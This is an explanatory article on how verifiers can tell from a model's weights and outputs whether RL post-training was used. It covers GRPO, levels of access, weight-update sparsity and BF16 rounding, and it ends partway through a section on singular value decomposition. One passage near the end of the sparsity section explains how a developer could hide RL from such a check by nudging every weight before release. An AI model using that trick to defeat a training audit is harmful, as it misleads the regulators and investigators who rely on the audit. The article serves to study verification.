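# Detecting reinforcement-learning post-training from a language model's weights and outputs

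## What post-training does to a model, and what a verifier can examine

Detecting reinforcement-learning post-training means trying to determine, from the finished language model alone, whether its developer used reinforcement learning (RL), which kind, and how much. Post-training is all the training that follows the first long pass over large text corpora, and it may or may not include RL. In RL, the model generates answers, some procedure scores them, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Whether a developer used RL matters to regulators, because some laws count the computation that goes into it, and to investigators after an accident. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) also traces demand for the forensic examination of models to mergers, restructuring and vendor assurance. A verifier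 is anyone who checks claims about a model's training without taking the developer's word.

### From pretraining to the released weights

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software then draws one, appends it, and repeats the process. The model computes these probabilities using its weights, which are numbers, often billions of them, that training changes. A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights at one moment, and a training stage starts from its parent checkpoint.

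The developer first pretrains the model to predict the next token of a very large corpus. The result, a base model, does little except continue text. In an example from Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a base model is given a question about the capital of France and adds the same question about Germany and Italy. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually follows, in which the developer trains the model to reproduce example responses and it starts to answer questions. The developer then tunes the model on human preferences, and after that uses RL on tasks whose results a program can check.

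The ratio of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data to RL data has changed considerably. InstructGPT, whose recipe OpenAI reused for ChatGPT, was trained with SFT on roughly 10,000 examples and then RL on 31,000 prompts. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from the research institute Ai2, used about a million SFT examples, about a million preference pairs, and RL with checkable rewards on only about 10,000 prompts.

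The sequence of post-training stages also varies between models. DeepSeek-AI (2025) reported in *DeepSeek-R1* that R1-Zero was trained by RL directly on the base model, with no SFT. R1 went through SFT on a small curated set of reasoning examples, then a large RL stage, a second round of SFT, and a second RL stage. A verifier who compares R1 with its base model therefore sees the combined effect of all four stages and has to separate them.

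Lambert describes newer pipelines in which a developer trains several specialist models with SFT and extensive RL, then combines their skills in one student by on-policy distillation, where the student learns from the specialists on text it generates. Kimi K3 had nine specialists, and Nemotron 3 Ultra and DeepSeek V4 had more than ten each. These pipelines make a verifier's task even harder, because much of the RL changes the weights of models that the developer never has to release.

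### Two training objectives

SFT and RL both change the weights in small steps, each in the direction that most improves some quantity. The quantity differs. For SFT it is the cross-entropy loss, which the training drives down. For one example it reads

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the example response with its $N$ tokens, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before it, $\theta$ is the full set of weights, and $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability the model gives to the example's next token. A token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss (in natural logarithms), and one with probability 0.9 adds 0.11. Pretraining uses the same loss on ordinary text. Every token of every example contributes to the weight update, even if the model gave it a very low probability beforehand.

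RL maximizes something else. Wang, Wong and Belkin (2025), in *RLSR*, write it in the standard form

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

$D$ is the set of training prompts, $\mathbb{E}$ means an average, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward, a number that scores response $y$ to prompt $x$. The notation $y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$ matters most for detection. It means that the response comes from the model's own current distribution, which makes the training on-policy, whereas in SFT the response comes from a file.

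The last term penalizes the model for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the checkpoint from which RL started, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. KL divergence, written $D_{\text{KL}}$, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is the average, weighted by the first distribution's probabilities, of the logarithm of the ratio of the first distribution's probability to the second's. If the reference model splits its probability evenly between two tokens and the trained model splits it 90 to 10, the divergence of the trained model from the reference is 0.53 bits. If the two models agree, it is zero.

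*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes RL post-training as redistributing probability within the pretrained distribution, since the model can earn reward only on answers it already sometimes produces and is penalized for drifting from a reference model. That is a good first approximation, but the penalty can allow a lot of drift. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek set the penalty coefficient $\beta$ to 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, over 10,400 steps. The penalty kept the model near a recent copy of itself, so a verifier cannot assume that the finished model is close to the base model.

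SFT raises the probability of particular strings, so an unusually high probability for a string is a sign that the model trained on it. In *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that RL on checkable rewards doesn't leave this sign, because it updates the model to increase reward, not to reproduce the wording of a reference answer.

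### One step of GRPO

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm used to train R1, turns the average in the RL objective into a change of weights. The training software samples a group of answers, called rollouts, to one question from the current model. DeepSeek sampled 16 per question, each up to 32,768 tokens long at first and 65,536 later. A program then scores every rollout. In a simple case, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, though R1-Zero also earned reward for putting its reasoning inside the required tags.

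Next the software subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

$G$ is the size of the group and $A_i$ is the advantage of answer $i$, meaning how much better it did than the others in its group. If 4 of 16 answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is right, that answer gets +3.87. If all are right, or all wrong, every reward equals the mean and the rewards cause no update. PPO, the older algorithm that GRPO simplifies, trains a second network to predict the expected reward; GRPO uses the group mean instead.

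The update then raises the probability of answers with positive advantage and lowers the others. In full, for one question, it maximizes

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \| \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big), \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_i \mid x)}$$

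where $\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}$ is the model that generated the answers and $\rho_i$ is the factor by which answer $i$ has become more or less likely since. The clip function confines $\rho_i$ to a band of width $\varepsilon$ on either side of 1, so that a single batch cannot earn ever more credit by pushing one answer ever further. Every token in an answer receives the same advantage, the wrong turns in a right answer included. DeepSeek put 32 questions into each step, which makes 512 rollouts, and over 10,400 steps that comes to about 5.3 million sampled answers.

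### Where the reward comes from

The GRPO step does not depend on where the reward comes from. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a reward model, a separate network that the developer has fitted to human choices between pairs of responses. In verifiable-reward RL (RLVR), it comes from a program that compares a final answer with the known one or runs unit tests on code. Wang and colleagues state that the two share one objective and differ only in the definition of the reward. This makes it harder to tell from the weights which one was used.

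Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on fixed pairs of responses, one better and one worse, to raise the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, measured against a reference model. It uses no separate reward model and, in its standard form, no sampling during training. Lambert does not class it as an RL algorithm, although people often group it with RLHF because it addresses the same preference problem.

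These categories overlap. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, ran an on-policy version of DPO, with pairs that came from the model being trained. They also trained models to reason at length before answering, which people associate with RLVR, but rewarded them with an RLHF-style preference model. DeepSeek combined both kinds of reward in the last RL stage of R1, which ran for 1,700 steps and added preference-based rewards to the program-checked ones for the final 400. Lambert points out that even "on-policy" is approximate, because large systems generate rollouts and update weights in parallel, so the rollouts come from a slightly outdated copy of the model.

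One effect of repeated RL steps on the output is easy to state in advance. Reward goes to some of the answers that the model already gives, their probability rises, and the alternatives fade. Entropy is the measure for this. At position $t$ it is

$$H_t = -\sum_{v \in V} p_t(v)\,\log_2 p_t(v)$$

where $V$ is the vocabulary and $p_t(v)$ the probability of token $v$ at that position. Four equally likely tokens give an entropy of 2 bits; if one of the four has 97 per cent and the others 1 per cent each, the entropy is 0.24 bits.

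### Four levels of access

The tests a verifier can run depend on its access to the model and related records. Outside evaluators usually describe access as white-box, grey-box or black-box, but definitions of grey-box vary. For Dehghantanha and Homayoun, a grey-box investigator has logs, prompts and tool records but nothing from inside the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) includes token probabilities and hidden activations in grey-box access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) does much the same, but puts training data and documentation in a separate category. For detecting RL, it is clearer to describe access by the specific materials the verifier has.

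A verifier who has the weights and the parent checkpoint can subtract one from the other to see how many weights stayed the same (update sparsity, which depends partly on rounding in number formats such as BF16) and in which directions the others moved. The parent has to be the checkpoint from just before RL, because a comparison with the public base model would also measure the changes made by SFT.

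A verifier who has only the weights of the model being examined cannot subtract an earlier checkpoint's weights from them. The verifier can still run the model on any prompt and read every output probability, but has no earlier checkpoint's outputs to compare them with.

Some services return the probabilities of output tokens along with the text, which is enough for some measurements. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) found that post-trained models have three to four times lower entropy when they continue their own text than when they continue text from elsewhere, across model families and sizes. They compare these models with pretrained ones, so the finding points to post-training in general and does not isolate RL. Tao and colleagues call their contamination test black-box, but it compares sequences of token entropies, and each entropy $H_t$ is a sum over the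 whole vocabulary. A service that reports only the few most likely tokens supplies only part of that sum.

A verifier who sees only text must estimate probabilities by sampling repeatedly. A token with a probability of one in a thousand appears about once in a thousand samples, so rare alternatives take many samples to observe. The verifier is also sampling from a service whose operator may lower the temperature (a setting that sharpens the distribution before each draw), route requests to different models, or update the model without notice. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that outside parties often get only text access, and at the developer's discretion.

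| Signature | Weights and parent | Weights alone | Output probabilities | Text alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weights unchanged | yes | no | no | no |
| Location and direction of weight changes | yes | no | no | no |
| Entropy and diversity of outputs | yes, before and after | yes | yes, if the service reports enough tokens | rough estimate from repeated samples |
| Calibration (match between confidence and accuracy) | yes, before and after | yes | yes | only from stated confidence or repeated answers |
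| Style of reasoning traces | yes, before and after | yes | if the service shows them | if the service shows them |
| Response to problems seen in training | yes, before and after | yes | yes | weakly |

### Three questions

A verifier needs different evidence to determine whether a model was trained with RL, which kind was used, and how much was applied. A signature that is sufficient to answer one of these questions can be useless for the next.

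A signature shows that a model had RL only if it is absent, or much weaker, in models that had only SFT. Comparing a post-trained model with its base does not establish this, because most recipes also apply SFT to the base model, which could explain the difference. Whether DPO counts as RL depends on the definition. In Lambert's usage it does not, so a model trained with SFT and DPO had no RL, even if its outputs resemble those of a model that did.

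To identify the kind of RL, a verifier has to distinguish models trained with the same algorithm but different rewards, so any difference must come from what the rewards favoured. Long reasoning before an answer is an obvious but inconclusive sign of RLVR. RLVR usually trains models to do it, but the models that Bhaskar and colleagues trained with a preference reward do it too, and a model can also learn it through SFT on another model's reasoning.

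The amount of RL is the hardest thing for a verifier to determine. A useful signature would have to keep growing as the developer uses more compute. Tao and colleagues point to work in which entropy drops steeply early in RL, and a measure that has mostly fallen by then reveals little about later steps. Some RL compute also has hardly any effect on the weights, because it goes to generating and scoring rollouts as well as updating the model. For example, if the model generates 16 answers to a hard question, at up to 65,536 tokens each, and all are wrong, it has generated as many as a million tokens, but every answer has an advantage of zero.

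## How many weights RL changes, and how far rounding explains it

A verifier who holds a model and its parent checkpoint can begin by lining up the two files and counting the weights that are the same in both. Update sparsity is that count as a share of all the weights. For a parent $\theta^0$ and a trained model $\theta^1$ with $n$ weights each,

$$S_\tau(\theta^0,\theta^1) = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\, i : |\theta^1_i-\theta^0_i| \le \tau \,\}$$

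The symbol # means "the number of", and $\tau$ is the tolerance, the largest difference that still counts as no change. With $\tau = 0$, a weight counts as unchanged only if its stored value is identical in both files. A sparsity of 80 per cent means that four in five weights did not change. Sparsity here describes only the change in the weights; the finished model has about as many non-zero weights as its parent.

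### Public checkpoints before and after RL

The idea that a high count of unchanged weights marks RL comes from Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, presented at NeurIPS. They compared ten models published by other teams with their parent models, using a tolerance of $10^{-5}$, and found that RL had left between 68.5 and 96.0 per cent of the weights unchanged. They use "RL" broadly, to include DPO and its relatives KTO, ORPO and SimPO, which learn from fixed preference data.

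DeepSeekMath 7B, trained with GRPO, had the lowest share of unchanged weights, and Eurus 7B, trained with KTO, had the highest. R1-Zero kept 86.0 per cent of the weights of its base model, DeepSeek-V3, even after thousands of steps of RL. Within a family, larger models tended to change less. The DPO stage of Tülu 3 left 81.4 per cent of weights unchanged in the 8-billion-weight model and 95.2 per cent in the 70-billion-weight model.

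By contrast, SFT left only 6 to 15 per cent of the weights unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues measured this by comparing the base model with the checkpoint after SFT for two sizes of Tülu 3 and one of Eurus-2.

Two further results somewhat narrow the wide gap between 15 and 68.5 per cent, which would make a good test if it held. An appendix lists another ORPO model, Mistral ORPO alpha, at 53.2 per cent. When Mukherjee and colleagues ran DPO on the 8-billion-weight Tülu 3 parent with Tülu's own preference data, they got 63.3 per cent, compared with 81.4 for the public model from the same parent. Details of the recipe can evidently shift the count by almost 20 points even when the algorithm, parent and data stay the same.

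Within a model, the changes were spread fairly evenly over the layers and weight matrices, except that the normalization layers, which rescale the signal between the other layers, received almost none. The changes were also close to full rank, where the rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it contains. LoRA, a popular resource-efficient method of fine-tuning, forces the change in each matrix to have a low rank, but in four RL models the average rank was 99.2 to 99.8 per cent of the maximum. Even if training changes only a fifth of the entries of a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, at scattered places, each row of the difference has about 800 non-zero entries, and such a matrix almost always has full rank.

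### Does RL pick out a particular subnetwork?

Mukherjee and colleagues also asked whether RL reliably changes the same subnetwork of the parent model. They compared pairs of runs from the same parent and measured what share of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other. If the two sets were unrelated, that share would equal the fraction of all weights that the other run changed.

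The sets of weights changed by two DPO runs that differed only in their random seed overlapped by about 60.5 per cent, against 36.7 per cent by chance. A harder test compared a DPO model with one trained on different data, from a different seed, using PRIME, an RL method that also rewards intermediate steps. PRIME had changed 59.1 per cent of the weights that DPO changed, against 23.0 per cent by chance. DPO had changed 33.2 per cent of the weights that PRIME changed, against 12.9 per cent by chance. Both figures are about two and a half times chance, so the overlap is real, though far from complete.

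They also tried to rebuild the RL model by training only the subnetwork, the weights that had changed. Starting again from the parent, they trained on the same data with the same settings, but set the gradient to zero for every other weight before each update. The new DPO model agreed with the original on 94.0 per cent of its weights, and the new PRIME model on 90.5 per cent. Accuracy was similar or slightly higher. The new DPO model averaged 41.9 per cent on five tests, against 40.3 for the original, and the new PRIME model scored 72.2 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems, against 69.8.

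At a looser tolerance of $10^{-4}$, the retrained and original models matched on every weight, which Mukherjee and colleagues take as evidence that the two runs converge on nearly the same model. This evidence is weak because their learning rate, which sets the size of each step, was $5 \times 10^{-7}$, so a weight would need about 200 full steps in one direction to move by $10^{-4}$. The parent model, without any RL, might come close to passing the same test.

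### Sparse SFT and dense DPO

Comparing RL with SFT mixes two differences, the algorithm and the source of the training text. Mukherjee and colleagues separated them, and their controls matter more for detection than the headline figures.

One control was rejection-sampling fine-tuning. The model answers a set of questions, a program discards the wrong answers, and the model is then trained on the right ones with ordinary SFT. This method has no RL objective, yet it left 91.2 per cent of the weights of Qwen2.5-Math-7B unchanged. RAFT++, which repeats the cycle of sampling and training many times, left 69.4 per cent unchanged. The opposite control was DPO on preference pairs unlike anything the model would write, with no earlier SFT stage to make the pairs familiar. In two models trained this way, only 6.8 and 7.7 per cent of the weights stayed the same.

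| Share of weights unchanged (%) | Text close to the model's own | Text from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 91.2 and 69.4 | 6.8 |
| DPO | 81.4 | 6.8 and 7.7 |

In the table, the number of weights that change can be predicted from whether the model already assigned high probability to the training text, and whether the training was RL makes little difference. A verifier who found 90 per cent of the weights unchanged could infer that the model had probably trained on such text, but not that the training was RL.

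Other proposed causes explained the sparsity poorly. A penalty for drifting from the reference model, which should hold weights in place, made little difference. One GRPO run with the penalty left 69.8 per cent of weights unchanged, and one without it left 68.8 per cent. SimPO has no such penalty, and its updates were also sparse.

Mukherjee and colleagues favour the intuitive explanation that a model needs little adjustment to produce a sequence it already gives high probability, so most weights don't change. They concede that they varied one factor at a time and sometimes had to use public checkpoints, whose developers had chosen different learning rates, batch sizes and training lengths. The main concern is the learning rate, because of how computers store the weights.

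### Rounding, step by step

Developers usually release and run language models in BF16, a format that stores each number in 16 bits. One bit holds the sign, eight hold the power of two just below the number's size, and seven hold the number's position between that power of two and the next. Seven bits can distinguish 128 positions, so BF16 has 128 evenly spaced values between 1 and 2, another 128 between 2 and 4, and 128 between 1/128 and 1/64. The gaps between values are therefore wider for larger numbers.

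A typical weight is about 0.01. Between 1/128 (0.0078) and 1/64 (0.0156), neighbouring BF16 values are $2^{-14}$ apart, or about $6.1 \times 10^{-5}$. The BF16 value nearest to 0.01 is 0.0100098, and the next one up is 0.0100708. If one training step adds $3 \times 10^{-6}$, a normal step size in RL, to a weight stored as 0.0100098, the result is 0.0100128. This rounds back to 0.0100098, so the stored weight doesn't change.

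The effect of further steps depends on how the training software stores the weights. If it stores them only in BF16, the second step also starts from 0.0100098 and is rounded away like the first. A thousand such steps would leave the weight unchanged.

Most developers instead keep a master copy of every weight in 32 bits, which is precise enough for the steps to add up, and round to BF16 only for computation. After ten steps in one direction, the weight in the master copy is 0.0100398, just short of the halfway point at 0.0100403. The eleventh step crosses it, and the BF16 value jumps to 0.0100708. A verifier comparing BF16 checkpoints would see no change for ten steps and then a change twenty times the size of a single step.

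The same arithmetic at other sizes shows how strongly the outcome depends on the weight:

| Size of weight | Gap to the next BF16 value | Steps of $3\times10^{-6}$ before the stored value changes (with a 32-bit master copy) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | $7.6\times10^{-6}$ | 2 |
| 0.003 | $1.5\times10^{-5}$ | 3 |
| 0.01 | $6.1\times10^{-5}$ | 11 |
| 0.1 | $4.9\times10^{-4}$ | 82 |
| 1 | $7.8\times10^{-3}$ | about 1,300 |

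This may be why the normalization layers looked frozen. Their scaling weights usually start pretraining at 1, and a weight that stays near that size needs hundreds of steps in the same direction before its BF16 value changes.

### Gradients reach nearly every weight

Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, tested whether rounding produces the sparsity. They used GRPO to train five instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, on competition mathematics. Each run lasted 400 steps at a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-6}$, and they repeated each with four random seeds. At every step they recorded the gradient, which is the direction and strength of the push on each weight, and checked which BF16 values had changed. They counted a value as unchanged only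 if it matched bit for bit.

About 99 per cent of the weights had a non-zero gradient at each step. But between 98.9 and 99.4 per cent of the stored weights didn't change from one step to the next, and the figure stayed above 98 per cent even on the step that changed the most weights. Mukherjee and colleagues had used saved checkpoints to describe about 70 per cent of the weights in a PRIME run as untouched throughout training. In a saved BF16 checkpoint, a weight that never had a gradient looks the same as one whose updates were too small to change its stored value.

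The size of the push follows from the optimizer. Nearly all language-model training uses some version of Adam, which keeps a running average of each weight's gradient, $\hat m$, and of the gradient's square, $\hat v$, and changes the weight by

$$\Delta w = -\,\eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If every gradient became a thousand times smaller, the top and bottom of the fraction would shrink together and the step would stay the same size. When a weight's gradient keeps the same sign, the step is about $\eta$. When the sign keeps flipping, the average on top cancels out and the step is close to zero. Miahi and Belilovsky prove that it can never exceed $10\eta$ with Adam's common default settings, or about $1.4\eta$ with the settings that the developers of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek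 models use.

Half a BF16 gap is roughly 1/256 of the weight, so rounding usually erases a single step of size $\eta$ on any weight larger than $256\eta$. For $\eta = 3 \times 10^{-6}$, that limit is about 0.00077. In the five models, 94.8 to 97.6 per cent of the weights were larger than this, and the median weight was 13 to 23 times larger. These percentages are a little below the observed sparsity, as expected, because gradients that change sign also cancel many of the steps on small weights.

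If rounding is the cause, larger steps should leave fewer weights unchanged. Raising the learning rate from $5 \times 10^{-7}$ to $5 \times 10^{-6}$ did steadily lower sparsity, the share of unchanged weights, whether the checkpoints were one step apart or 32. The drop was small, and more than 97 per cent of the weights still matched across 32 steps at the highest rate. Beyond about $5 \times 10^{-6}$ the RL runs became unstable, so a developer can't easily raise the rate far enough to escape the effect. The warm-up period gave further evidence. As the learning rate climbed from zero to its full value over the first 20 steps, sparsity fell from near 100 per cent to about 98 around step 20, and then recovered.

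Changes also accumulate much more slowly than they would if each step altered a new random 1 per cent of the weights. In that case, only about 72 per cent of the weights would be the same after 32 steps, but more than 97 per cent were. The same few weights must be changing repeatedly, or changing and then changing back.

Even with a master copy of the weights in 32 bits, few BF16 values change in a single step. Miahi and Belilovsky trained the Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights that way, and more than 99.4 per cent of its BF16 values stayed the same at each step. Near the model's median weight, 0.0177, neighbouring BF16 values are about $1.2 \times 10^{-4}$ apart, or 40 full steps. If all weights of that size moved steadily in one direction, about one in 40 (2.5 per cent) would change at each step. Fewer than 0.6 per cent of all weights did, so most weights were not moving steadily.

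That observation offers a way to reconcile the two explanations. Under Adam, weak gradients alone can't explain why training on familiar text would leave the weights unchanged, because the optimizer scales weak gradients up. The weights could still stay the same if the updates from successive batches tended to cancel. Unfamiliar text needs the same correction in batch after batch, so its updates would add up until the weights crossed into the next stored value. Neither paper measures this, so it is a conjecture.

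Learning rates could also explain part of the difference between RL and SFT, since developers commonly run SFT at higher rates than RL. A clean test would run SFT on outside text at RL's learning rate, for the same number of steps, and save the result in the same format. If 90 per cent of the weights stayed the same, the number of changed weights would be very weak evidence of what text the model was trained on.

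Miahi and Belilovsky cite *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) as finding that training entirely in 32 bits gave equal performance and no sparsity. Zhu and colleagues, however, argue that rounding hides small changes but doesn't explain where the visible ones occur.

Rounding explains part of the overlap between runs. After rounding, a small step shows up only in small weights, and the parent determines which weights are small, so two runs from the same parent should share many of their changes whatever the data or algorithm. Mukherjee and colleagues calculate the chance level by assuming that every weight is equally likely to change. A fairer baseline would draw random weights of matching size, and only the overlap above that level would need another explanation.

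### Sending only the weights that changed

The number of weights that change matters in practice because the machines that generate rollouts must receive updated weights from the training machine every few minutes. A model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes in BF16. Miahi and Belilovsky built PULSESync, which sends only the positions and new values of the weights that changed.

They used it to train two 7-billion-weight Qwen models over the public internet, one on mathematics and one on programming problems, with volunteers' machines generating the rollouts. The average upload was 108 megabytes, about 130 times smaller than the full model. A checksum after each transfer confirmed that the receiving machine held exactly the same weights as the trainer. Both models' accuracy on held-out problems rose by about 50 percentage points.

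For detection, this is better evidence than another checkpoint comparison, because an error in counting unchanged weights would have broken the checksums and no result depended on a tolerance. It also shows that a model can learn a great deal while each transfer, covering up to eight training steps, changes very few stored values. The figures cover updates a few steps apart in RL runs at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, so a verifier cannot use them to predict how many weights will differ between a parent and a finished model.

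### How the tolerance changes the answer

A verifier comparing two BF16 files needs no tolerance for numerical error, because each stored value is exact. Below 1/512 (about 0.002) in magnitude, neighbouring BF16 values are at most $7.6 \times 10^{-6}$ apart, so with a tolerance of $10^{-5}$ a weight can move to the next value and still count as unchanged. Above that threshold, any change between BF16 values exceeds $10^{-5}$, and the tolerance has no effect. The tolerance therefore hides changes in the smallest weights, which RL changes most easily.

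Mukherjee and colleagues report sparsity at several tolerances. The finest is $10^{-8}$, which for nearly all weights is the same as requiring identical values.

| Model and method | Unchanged at $10^{-8}$ (%) | Unchanged at $10^{-5}$ (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral ORPO alpha | 50.4 | 53.2 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B, GRPO | 68.1 | 68.5 |
| Eurus-2 7B, PRIME | 75.3 | 77.0 |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B, PPO | 52.5 | 80.8 |
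| Tülu 3 8B, DPO | 76.0 | 81.4 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, SimPO | 59.4 | 89.1 |
| Tülu 3 70B, DPO | 87.6 | 95.2 |
| Eurus 7B, KTO | 71.8 | 96.0 |

The tolerance hardly matters for some models, but it hides changes in 28 per cent of all weights in the Math-Shepherd model, which learned mathematics through PPO. It also affects the ranking, as Eurus 7B has the highest sparsity at $10^{-5}$ but falls below Eurus-2 and both Tülu models at $10^{-8}$. By exact count, RL leaves about 50 to 88 per cent of weights unchanged, well above the 6 to 15 per cent after SFT, which an exact count could only lower. The gap between RL and SFT therefore remains, but a verifier who applied a threshold from one study to counts from another could easily get the wrong answer.

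With a larger cut-off, the measured share of changed weights can fall to 0.00 per cent. In the self-published book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) counted a weight as changed only if it had moved by more than 1 per cent of the standard deviation of the weights in its matrix. He found that 0.00 per cent of weights met this threshold in both a 14-billion-weight model after 200 steps of RL on all its weights and a 32-billion-weight model after 100 steps of RL through LoRA. He concludes that the 5-to-30-per-cent subnetwork is a folk claim, and that RL spreads tiny shifts over the whole model.

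The two results are easier to reconcile than Verma suggests. His threshold, which he describes as small, is one per cent of the weights' standard deviation. In the models that Miahi and Belilovsky measured, the typical weight implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.015 to 0.03, so the threshold would be 0.00015 to 0.0003, at least 15 times the tolerance of Mukherjee and colleagues. A weight near 0.01 that moves to the next BF16 value shifts by 0.00006, which Mukherjee and colleagues would count as a change and Verma would not. Verma's figures therefore show that the changes are small, but not how many stored values differ.

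In his other comparison, the full fine-tune moved the weights about seven times as far, relative to their size, as the LoRA run did. The two runs also differed in length and model size, so the ratio is only suggestive. LoRA doesn't train the layers that turn tokens into vectors and back into probabilities, so those layers didn't change at all.

### A random 1 per cent of the weights is enough

RL can work as well on a small random subset of a model's weights as on all of them, which suggests that it doesn't rely on a special subnetwork. In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) picked 1 per cent of the weights in each matrix at random, froze the rest, and trained with verifiable-reward RL. They tried 20 random choices on Qwen models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, using mathematics problems and a name-sorting task. Nearly all of the 20 matched or beat training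 on every weight.

A typical pair of random selections shared only 0.5 per cent of the weights that were in at least one of them, as expected by chance. Training a random selection also worked better than training only the first layer or only the last. Performance held up with as few as 0.05 per cent of the weights and fell sharply at about 0.01 per cent, which is about 150,000 weights in the larger model.

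The result has limits. The models were small, the runs lasted only 100 to 150 steps, and training collapsed more often than it does when all the weights are trained. Adewuyi and colleagues also had to raise the learning rate a hundredfold, from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-4}$, to make it work. At that rate, a single full step moves a weight near 0.01 past the next BF16 value, so rounding no longer erases the updates.

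If, as their finding suggests, an arbitrary 1 per cent of the weights can hold what a model learns from RL, then the success of Mukherjee and colleagues in retraining only the 20 per cent or so that had changed doesn't show that those weights were special. Adewuyi and colleagues argue that RL keeps each update close to the current model, so only a few dozen directions of change affect the model's behaviour, and almost any sufficiently large set of weights can produce them.

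This is a problem for a verifier, because a developer can choose how many weights change independently of how much the model learns. The same holds for SFT. Adewuyi and colleagues cite Xu and Zhang (2024), in which SFT on a random 0.001 per cent of the weights succeeded on language tasks.

### What produces a misleading count

A high count of unchanged weights indicates that the steps were small, that the format was coarse, and that the model probably trained on text close to its own. RL as developers usually run it meets all three conditions, but so do several other kinds of training, which produce the test's false positives. The best documented is SFT on the model's own filtered answers. DPO after SFT on similar data is another if, like Lambert, one does not count DPO as RL. On-policy distillation from RL-trained specialists is probably a third, because the student could show a sparse update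 without going through RL itself, but none of these studies measured it.

SFT leaves most weights unchanged if they are frozen, and a very short SFT run at a low learning rate should do the same through rounding. Coarser number formats would make it harder still to tell RL from SFT by counting unchanged weights. Miahi and Belilovsky estimate that, at the same step size, about 99.7 per cent of weights would stay unchanged per step in an 8-bit format and about 99.85 per cent in a 4-bit one. They projected these figures from the spacing of the values and did not train in either format, but it is hard to doubt that coarser formats would leave more weights unchanged.

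The most likely cause of a false negative is comparing the model with the wrong parent. Suppose SFT leaves 10 per cent of the weights unchanged and RL then leaves 80 per cent unchanged. If the two stages act independently, a verifier who has only the original base model would find about 8 per cent unchanged and conclude there had been no RL. SFT after RL, as in DeepSeek-R1's training, has the same effect.

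RL can also produce a low count on its own, as it did in Mistral ORPO alpha and the DPO models trained on unfamiliar text, if those methods are considered RL. Training and releasing the weights in 32 bits would remove the sparsity entirely. If the developer kept a 32-bit master copy and handed it over, the verifier could round both models to BF16 and recover a count. Weights that had never passed through BF16 before release would first have to go through the same conversion as the parent.

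A developer who wanted to hide RL could also move every weight to a neighbouring BF16 value just before release, which would reduce the count of unchanged weights to zero. This would probably damage the model only slightly, because rounding to BF16 already shifts weights by up to half the distance between neighbouring values.

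## Which weights move, and in what direction

Slightly changing every stored value before release would reduce the count of unchanged weights to zero, but it would barely alter the larger structure of each weight matrix. A verifier who has the parent checkpoint can also measure how far training moved the weights and in which direction.

### Strengths and directions

A model keeps most of its weights in matrices, tables of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another. The singular value decomposition (SVD) splits a matrix into separate routes from input to output:

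$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Here $v_i$ is an input direction, $u_i$ is an output direction and $\sigma_i$ is a singular value. For each $i$, the matrix multiplies the component of its input along $v_i$ by $\sigma_i$ and adds the result to its output along $u_i$. The input directions are at right angles to one another, as are the output directions, and the singular values are ordered from largest to smallest. The full list of singular values is the matrix's spectrum.

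If a matrix has singular values 10 and 1, training could raise the 10 to 11, which changes the spectrum but not the singular directions. Training could instead rotate both output directions together by five degrees, which changes what the matrix does but leaves the spectrum unchanged.

For a parent matrix $W_0$ and a trained matrix $W_1$, the relative size of the change is

$$r_\Delta = \frac{\lVert W_1-W_0\rVert_F}{\lVert W_0\rVert_F}$$

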